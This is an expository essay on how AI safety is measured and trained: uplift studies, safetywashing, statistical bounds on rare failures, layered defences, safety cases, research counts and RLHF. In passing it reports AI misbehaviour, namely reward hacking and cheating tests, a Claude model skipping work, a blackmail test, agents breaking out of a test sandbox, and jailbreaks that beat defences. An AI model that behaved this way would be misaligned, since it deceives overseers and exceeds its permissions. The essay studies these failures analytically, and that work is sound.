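When a filter blocks an answer that any search engine would give, it doesn't prevent much harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring "uplift", the extra harm people can do with a model compared with the tools they already have. It proposes comparing a baseline of people using ordinary tools such as web search with people who also use the AI system, and with the AI system working alone. Uplift is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the AI didn't help. The results for the AI alone show whether people contributed anything or merely passed on its answers.

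Researchers could measure how much a model helps volunteers with a dangerous task, with a safety mechanism on and then off, to see how much of that help the mechanism removes. They can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, though, so they have to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one, and success at those may be a poor predictor of success at the dangerous task.

A study with few participants may fail to detect a real difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Researchers who then find no significant effect should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing uplift studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had samples that were too small, lacked control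 groups or used methods too different to compare. They suggest that government AI institutes review each study's plan before researchers collect data.

Comparing an old model with a new one has another weakness. The new model usually differs in much more than its safety training, so it may do better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check whether a test has this problem. They collected chat models' scores on a dozen capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a model's capability score.

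Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
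| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

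For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or training compute. A company could therefore raise its truthfulness score by training a bigger model and present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". A low correlation makes it less likely that a higher score merely reflects a bigger model, but it does not prove that the benchmark is any good.

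These correlations come from models available in 2024, and Ren and colleagues say that researchers should recheck them as training methods change. An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high, since users benefit when a model repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. But the score alone gives no reason to credit a safety technique or to expect it to help with the next problem.

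The difficulty largely disappears when researchers test one model with and without the mechanism. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It can fairly compare two methods on one model, but across models it had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. They doubt that researchers will keep to same-model comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because there is then pressure to raise the score by any means. Leike's evidence that newer models do better in Anthropic's audits compares generations of models, so on its own it cannot separate the effect of safety training from the effects of everything else that changed.

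Testing the same model with and without the mechanism also shows what is lost by using it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call this loss a "safety tax" that consists mainly of lost performance. A higher tax gives developers more reason not to use the mechanism. They point out that nobody could cause a catastrophe with the AI of 2010, but that a proposal to build nothing better would fail because people would have to give up too much.

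Small error rates matter more with many users. A filter that wrongly blocks one request in 1,000 would turn away 10,000 requests a day on a service that receives ten million. Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the company's computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* in August 2026. Whether that is too much depends on the danger. A company might accept it for a model that could break into other companies' systems, but not for a cheap translation service.

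### What a clean test result proves

If testers send a protected model 10,000 requests and see no failures, the model may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that the testers missed it by chance. Probability theory can put an upper limit on the plausible failure rate.

If the model fails on each request with probability p, it handles one request safely with probability 1 − p. It handles n independent requests safely with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

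(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a technique fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. At any higher rate, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

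If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be lower, but the test cannot rule this one out. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive in use. Published results can fail the independence condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results that AI developers reported. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and an Anthropic figure counted whole challenges, with 30 attempts allowed at each, so neither number can simply be used as n. A bare "0%" is even less useful,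 since it may be rounded and readers don't know how many trials it covers. The audit covers one early document for each developer, so it does not establish how common such reporting is.

Asking a model each question only once can also mislead. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested a small Gemma model from Google on the same prompts repeatedly. Even on the least random setting, about 5.5% of the answers were failures. Asking each prompt once can still give a fair average over a large set, but one good answer is weak evidence of how the model will respond to that prompt next time.

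Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 answers from each model. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. Gemma produced almost none, but in 14.1% of cases it failed to refuse when it should have. A company that predicts incidents by multiplying its failure rate by its traffic will get a very different number if it counts gibberish as a failure.

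Small tests can still be useful. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a result should sway someone who is undecided between two possible failure rates. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, a result with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it should hardly change the mind of someone deciding between those two rates. Kaur, who works at a software-security company, examined eight sets of tests and found them large enough for common kinds of harm but roughly a thousand times too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

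A single failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model is able to do the harmful thing, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Recording only passes and failures discards information about how likely a model is to fail. If a model refuses a request, the tester records a pass, even though the model might have complied on one attempt in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad behavior, to estimate what will happen when a model receives far more requests than anyone tested.

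Their method starts with a sample of requests, for example 1,000, from the same source as those the model will receive later. The researchers estimate the elicitation probability of each request. They can ask the model many times and count the harmful answers, or save time by reading off the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer. They then look only at the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest of the 1,000 roughly indicates the worst to expect in 1,000 uses, and the tenth highest does the same for 100 uses.

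To extend this pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events, predicts that for many kinds of data the worst score will grow in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests:

worst score among n requests ≈ A + B × ln(n)

The researchers fit A and B to the ten highest scores in their sample. They can then put n = 100,000 into the equation and convert the predicted score back into a probability.

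Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by generating up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure developers. In the tests of the single most dangerous request, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

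The total risk can be high even when no single request looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. A developer who fixed the model's behavior only on requests that regularly produced harmful answers would miss this risk.

The method has only a modest record so far. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled, while popular services receive billions. They used models from 2024, and the results depend heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest. Others have since built on the idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar forecast for requests the researchers had held back, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) goes further, training a model so that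 forecasts of its worst behavior become more accurate. A developer who can forecast a failure can decide not to release the model, though the forecast does not fix the failure.

All these forecasts assume that later requests will resemble earlier ones, but attackers will try to make theirs different. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks. Blocking every attack on a fixed list of old ones is therefore weak evidence that a filter works.

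A high rate of successful attacks may also fail to show whether a model is safe. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, so its result can't help a tester tell them apart. If an attack worked 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% on safe ones, a single failed attempt would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts in Kaur's example of a rare harm. These figures are hypothetical, and testers seldom know the true ones. They also can't calculate what a cleverer attacker would have achieved, so a company that reports a failed attack should say who tried, for how long and what they knew about the defence.

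### When testing would take too long

Some dangers call for failure rates far too low for testers to observe. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software such as aircraft controls. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, one copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies together would shorten the wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

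Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how much programs would improve if engineers repaired each fault as they found it. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and just finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

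They concluded that testing cannot demonstrate such reliability in any practical amount of time, though the software might well be that reliable. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the engineering standard IEC 61508 also recognises this difficulty, although the standard recommends statistical testing for the most critical software.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing time drops to about 1.3 years. Chatbot developers can also save time by running many test conversations at once. But somebody has to judge every answer, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking the output often takes longer than producing it. Agents are harder to test because one trial may involve hours of work, and a harmful step may be hard to spot among the others.

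A large company could run enough tests to measure moderately rare failures, such as one bad answer in 100,000 requests. No one can run repeated trials of human extinction, so a developer would have to use knowledge of how the system works to argue that it meets Stuart Russell's limit of a one in 100 million chance of extinction a year.

### Whether layers of defence multiply

Companies try to reach low failure rates by combining several imperfect defences. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three filters, and each filter misses 10% of such requests. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (10% × 10% × 10%). But if all three miss the same requests, 10% get through. The actual rate can fall anywhere between these two figures, or below 0.1% if each filter tends to catch what the others miss.

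Butler and Finelli saw the same problem in aircraft software. Engineers had hoped that if separate teams each wrote a version of a program and the versions voted on each output, one team's mistake would not matter. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points.

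Experiments like this can reveal mistakes that defences share, but they can't rule out shared mistakes when the defences are very reliable. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, joint failures would be a thousand times more frequent, but engineers could watch the programs for a century and probably never see one.

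AI defences built from one model can share its blind spots, as Leike's automated researchers might. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a model that writes, defends and tests the same software may introduce a flaw, overlook it in review and then fail to test for it.

Measurements of AI defences are still scarce. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven layers of jailbreak defence around a single model. In all 15 pairs of layers that the researchers could compare, the two layers tended to miss the same attacks. The correlations ran from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the layers miss exactly the same attacks. When two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% would get through both if the misses were independent, 3.7% at a correlation of 0.30, and almost 8% at 0.75.

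Much of the correlation disappeared when the researchers grouped attacks by difficulty, so they could not tell whether the layers shared a particular weakness or whether some attacks were hard for any layer to stop. The distinction matters little to defenders in practice, since attackers will look for attacks that are hard to stop.

Dung and Mai extend the question to methods for training safer models. They compared seven methods with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability, and tentatively concluded that many methods share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, but it matters for research funding because a weaker method can add more protection if it fails in different cases. Suppose one filter misses 10% of attacks. Adding a second filter with exactly the same blind spots would stop no more attacks, while adding one that misses half of all attacks,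 independently of the first, would cut the total missed to 5%. A company that claims its layered defences make a system safer should therefore measure how many attacks get past all of them together, instead of testing each one separately and multiplying the miss rates.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Deciding whether a system is safe enough to use requires combining tests, forecasts and knowledge of its design. Companies in several dangerous industries do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could do the same, and OpenAI has since adopted safety cases.

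Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough." The arguments are the reasons for concluding that the system meets those objectives, starting from the assumption that it is unsafe. The evidence supports each step of the argument, and the scope is the set of conditions under which the conclusion holds. The developer normally writes the case, an independent reviewer looks for mistakes, and a board or regulator then decides what to do.

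In one worked sketch of a safety case, a developer wants to offer a model to anyone with a free online account. It aims to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Experts first identify the abilities a model would need to cause one, and the model is then tested for them. The evidence includes the test results, a report from outside attackers and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release. The case covers a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, as well as some further training. If the model exceeds those limits, the developer has to write a new case.

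Ordinary testing cannot come close to confirming a one-in-ten-million objective, so the assurance depends almost entirely on the argument that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker as models improve. A developer would then have to show that its safeguards hold, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to provide such assurance reliably for much more dangerous systems.

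Critics of safety cases in older industries have warned that they create false confidence, because a convincing document is easier to write than a sound one and few reviewers can tell the difference. A company that has to argue for a conclusion may well also stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though most practitioners think they do. Greenblatt thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence.

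Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, share some of this concern but blame the way AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case. They complain that most AI safety cases are started when the model is finished and rest on testers having found nothing wrong. They call the likely result "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made. In one published example, test results were followed by the conclusion that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

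Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its dangers at every stage of design, and that tests are only one part of the case for flying it. They want AI developers to begin the safety case before training and keep revising it until they retire the model. Developers would then have to explain choices that a final test cannot reveal, such as whether they changed the training to limit what the model learned about weapons.

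## Known failures set against available remedies

Critics say that safety research mainly produces lists of failures. People can partly check this claim against existing counts of published risks, proposed remedies, conference papers and the steps organisations took after an AI system went wrong. Researchers made most of these counts for other purposes, and the counts support a narrower claim than the one critics usually make.

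### Two lists from MIT

Two public databases at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seem to show the imbalance between known risks and remedies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks that classify the dangers of AI. Its companion, the *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, contains 831 ways to reduce risk from 13 documents.

That is about two risks for every mitigation, but the ratio mostly reflects how many documents the researchers read. The risk frameworks supplied about 23 entries each and the mitigation documents about 64 each, so a search through 74 mitigation documents might have found more mitigations than risks. Documents from two government bodies, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, account for 45% of the mitigations.

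The entries are also hard to compare. The risks range from fraud and cyberattacks to worse jobs, the energy use of data centres and the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. A single filter could reduce dozens of these risks, while some risks might need several remedies or have no technical remedy, so no particular ratio of remedies to risks would show that the field was healthy.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) classes only 101 of the 831 listed mitigations as technical or security measures. Just nine are methods for aligning a model with human values and intentions. Another 127 are tests and audits, which can find a failure but prevent it only if somebody acts on the result. Most of the rest concern management, such as risk committees, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A few, including "avoiding hype", fitted no category.

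A category with few entries can still be important. The nine alignment entries cover methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use widely and in which people's judgements supply the rewards. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of entries may not reflect how important a mitigation is or how many organisations have adopted it. They did not assess whether any of the 831 mitigations work or what they cost, and many entries do not name the risk they address.

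### What safety researchers publish

Conference papers are a better guide to how researchers spend their time. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics.

A language model read every title and abstract and kept 8,374 papers that seemed to be mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. A related model then reread those papers with longer instructions, dropped the ones that treated the subject as a side issue, and recorded the topic, methods and evidence of the rest. That left 4,226 papers on ethics and 2,182 on safety. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

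The topic labels allow a rough division of the safety papers into those that find failures and those that offer remedies, though Silva does not divide them this way.

| Main aim | Topics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a remedy | Alignment training (398), resistance to attack (127), safeguards (124), scalable oversight (113), monitoring (18), control of untrusted models (2) | 782 | 35.8% |
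| Understanding how models work inside | Interpretability (761) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Finding failures | Red-teaming (422), tests for harm and trustworthiness (91), scheming and deception (14), outside audits (13), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), models made faulty for study (3) | 554 | 25.4% |
| Other | Theory, policy, groups of AI systems, biological risk | 85 | 3.9% |

On this division, papers that offer remedies outnumber those that look for failures, but the lead depends on how ambiguous papers are classified. A paper on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, may also propose a defence, and a paper on resistance to attack may only measure how badly models resist. Counting the 127 papers on resistance to attack under failures would make the totals nearly equal, at 655 for remedies and 681 for failures. Even so, these figures give little reason to conclude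 that researchers have stopped proposing remedies.

The critics have a stronger case on evidence. Nearly 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, such as benchmark scores. Only 0.8%, or about 17 papers, use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit a system. Ethics papers use evidence from deployed systems six times as often, but still less than 5% of the time. A researcher can publish a safeguard that improves a benchmark score without anyone finding out what it does for real users.

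The same data bear on John Wentworth's complaint that researchers avoid the hard problems. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, shrank from 17.6% of safety papers at these conferences in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the number of agent foundations papers went from about six to about eight, so its share fell because research on other safety topics grew much faster, not because many theorists left.

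All of these numbers depend on what the models could learn from an abstract, and a paper might describe a test in real use without mentioning it there. To check the labels, Silva had a model from a different company repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first pass and 85% of the time on the broad topic group. One of the study's authors reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 96 of them.

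The definition of safety makes a bigger difference. Silva used a narrow definition centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller used a broader one that included the reliability of ordinary machine learning. Silva's first pass classified as safety research only 27.3% of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had given that label.

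Silva's count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, benchmark tracks and company reports, where much of the work that shaped this debate appeared. Anthropic described both its blackmail test and the retraining that followed in company reports, so the count misses a prominent failure and the attempt to fix it.

### Harm that the safety count leaves out

Silva collected these figures to support a different argument, that a field claiming to protect humanity ignores harm to Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva acknowledges that part of this gap comes from the study's definitions, which place most research on bias under ethics. Silva therefore also examined the words researchers used for racial harm, regardless of field. Of 254 papers that focused on race, three described the harm in terms of safety.

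In some of those papers, researchers found that safety mechanisms such as toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harmed users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Wrongly blocking one group's ordinary speech is one of a filter's drawbacks. Because the researchers framed these findings as ethics, someone who read only the safety papers would probably underestimate the harm the remedies do.

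### Remedies that leave few papers behind

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers research by five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, including work that Anthropic and OpenAI published on their own websites. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The companies' safety work focused increasingly on training and testing models before release.

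Strauss and colleagues then searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but it would have to miss a great many for these topics to make up a large share of the research. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' incentives, since a firm that studies how its product harms people may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Outside researchers have less to lose from such studies but cannot see the companies' records of what happens when people use the products.

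Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although they describe these methods as widely deployed. Judging progress by the number of papers would therefore make filters look neglected. A company can build and improve a filter for years without publishing anything, and it has some reason not to publish, because attackers could use the information.

Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. The data seem to lack the full version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Anthropic's papers in the sample have about 8,100 combined.

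A lack of papers is only weak evidence that a remedy does not exist or does not work. But it doesn't show that the remedy works either, and without papers outsiders cannot check. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to records from live systems, with legal protection for both sides.

### What organisations do after an incident

News reports also show which remedies people use. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, gathered 9,705 articles about incidents from three public databases. They used a language model to extract the actions that the organisations involved took in response, and it found at least one in 6,893 articles. They sorted these actions into MIT's mitigation categories, adding new ones where none fit.

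About 40% of the assigned labels belonged to the new categories. Organisations withdrew products, faced lawsuits, paid compensation and opened investigations, none of which had a clear place in MIT's list. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after a refund dispute that directly cost the airline only $482. Withdrawing a system stops it from failing again but also removes everything useful it did, so withdrawal provides little evidence about whether anyone can make such a system safe.

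Some of the responses hardly count as remedies. One new category, "Avoidance & Denial", covers cases where organisations reject responsibility or dispute that any harm occurred. Popchanovska and colleagues say these responses limit liability rather than reduce the harm.

The paper did not test which responses worked, despite its title. One of its examples shows why this is a serious gap. The model extracted nine actions from an article about YouTube's app for children, including removing more than 50 channels and enforcing the rules more tightly. According to the article's headline, the app was still showing disturbing videos.

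The articles also cover many kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, and several may describe the same incident. They show how organisations tend to react to incidents that the press covers, but not how to make a language model safer.

### Five problems, ten years later

Tracking individual problems over time avoids some of the trouble with totals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five practical research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that can result from poor design. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains them using the 2016 paper's example of a household cleaning robot.

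Two of the problems arise when designers give the robot the wrong objective. It may cause side effects, such as breaking a vase not mentioned in its instructions, or engage in reward hacking, such as sweeping dirt under a rug because its score depends on how clean the floor looks. Scalable oversight is the problem of guiding the robot when properly checking its work is too expensive to do often. Safe exploration means letting it try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Distributional shift occurs when the robot works in conditions unlike those it trained in, such as when it trained in small flats but has to clean a hospital.

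Researchers soon built tests for several of these problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented small simulated worlds for testing problems including side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. Standard learning programs learned to earn the visible reward well, but failed where that reward left out something people cared about. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reported that inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as an incomplete description of what people want, avoided side effects "to some degree".

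By 2026 each of the five problems had some remedy in use on language models.

| Problem | Remedy in 2026 | In use? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Safety training that covers what agents do as well as what chatbots say | Yes, in every production Claude model since Opus 4.5 | Anthropic reports improvement each time, but ran most of its controlled experiments on small and mid-sized models |
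| Reward hacking | Finding and correcting the training that rewarded cheating | Yes, though rewards based on a lie detector come from research | The lie detector cut lies from 25% to 5% in one experiment; Ryan Greenblatt still sees newer models invent ways to cheat |
| Scalable oversight | AI models that help people check other models' work | Partly; Claude reads most of the test transcripts for Jan Leike's team | A reviewing model caught some of the work Claude had skipped, but a misleading write-up could fool it |
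| Safe exploration | Sandboxes | Yes, during training and testing | Mostly a warning: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026 |
| Distributional shift | Safety training meant to carry over to new situations | Yes | In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 misbehaved far less often than Sonnet 4.5 in unfamiliar situations |

Researchers have worked on remedies for the problems they named, contrary to an old criticism. But most of the favorable results come from developers' own tests, and none of the evidence here measures how much a remedy reduces failures in ordinary use. Scalable oversight has the weakest remedy because a misleading write-up can fool the reviewer, which makes it least useful when people most depend on it. The table has no row for filters because the 2016 paper was about accidents, and filters mainly address misuse.

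The problem of side effects has also changed, mostly for reasons other than the research listed above. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* notes that the world contains too many kinds of "vases" for anyone to program a penalty for breaking each one. A robot would need to know the value of everything around it. Language models learned much of this from human writing, which developers trained them on to make them capable. The remaining problem is getting a model to act on what it knows. For instance, the Claude model that skipped parts of Greenblatt's projects understood his instructions well enough to admit that it had skipped them.

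Researchers continue to write lists of problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) followed an international meeting in May and presents a set of research problems as the most urgent. AI systems have changed enormously since 2016, so a new list does not show that work on the old one failed. The number of known problems can grow even while researchers make progress on each of them.

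### Whether a failure has to come before its remedy

Defenders of this research can reply that the lists have to come first. Saeri and colleagues call shared understanding "a precondition for effective risk management". They found that documents use "red teaming" to mean different activities by different people, so two companies could both promise to do it and do quite different things. A regulator who wants to require a safeguard must be able to define it and say what danger it should reduce.

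The reply is more convincing for experiments than for lists. An entry in MIT's repository names a danger and gives a source. An experiment such as Anthropic's blackmail test produces the failure itself, which people need as a baseline for judging a remedy.

Developers do not always need to reproduce a failure before guarding against it, though. A company can deny an agent access to the internet, or restrict who may use a powerful model, before anyone has shown exactly what would go wrong. Engineers in older industries often protect against whole classes of accident this way. If AI safety researchers waited for a demonstration of every failure, they would neglect such measures, and they could not address Nate Soares's concern about systems too dangerous to use in a demonstration.

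Reproducing a failure is not enough to remedy it, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the blackmail test but misbehaved elsewhere. Developers can aim to pass a well-known test, and passing it is easier than removing the tendency that made the test worth running.

To test whether catalogues lead to remedies, researchers could take the failures demonstrated in a given year and find how many later had a remedy that worked, and how long it took. None of these counts does that. MIT's two databases could provide a starting point, since Saeri and colleagues call matching mitigations to risks a critical next step. Each match would still need evidence that the mitigation reduces the risk, and researchers would have to collect that evidence for most of the 831 entries.

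## Training models to behave well

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the few alignment methods in MIT's database, helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. RLHF and the methods that followed it change the model's weights, so whatever a model learned, good or bad, stays with it wherever people use it.

### Learning from comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that these preferences are enough to train a model. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons between short video clips.

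With a language model, developers usually start by fine-tuning on worked examples. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score, r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

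P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If both answers get the same score, the predicted chance of either being chosen is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance of that choice is 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the algorithm changes the weights to bring the scores closer to what people chose.

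The reward model then takes the place of the human judges. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. A language model that trains against it for long enough can find strange text that scores well and that no person would choose. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and maximise the average of

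r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_start(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The developers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that is now 100 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.46 points.

The penalty limits how far the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. If people prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the reward model scores confident answers higher and the language model learns to give them.

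### Training on written rules

Thousands of separate choices also make it hard to see what values a model is learning. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that puts the values in a written list of principles. The model first answers a harmful request. The developers then show it a principle from the list, ask it to criticise and rewrite its answer, and fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices train the reward model. From there the process is the same as in RLHF. In the original version, people still made the comparisons that taught the model to be helpful.

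AI judges cost less than human ones, and outsiders can read and dispute a published principle. However, if an AI judge misapplies a principle, its judgements will pass the error on to the model being trained.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about the rules before it acts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, explains the steps in a talk (Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*):

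1. Developers give the model a task together with a written policy, and record its reasoning and its actions.
2. They keep only the runs in which the model behaved well and reasoned from the policy.
3. They remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on those runs, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.
4. They add reinforcement learning that rewards good actions and ignores the reasoning.

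The last step ignores the model's reasoning because rewarding reassuring thoughts might teach the model to write them regardless of what it was about to do.

Inoculation prompting aims to stop mild misbehavior learned in training from making a model more inclined to misbehave in general, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025). For example, some programming exercises may reward code that cheats the automatic checks, and a model that learns to cheat against its instructions may also learn to ignore instructions elsewhere. If the training prompt asks the model to cheat, it is following instructions when it writes the same code. The developers can leave that request out when they release the model.

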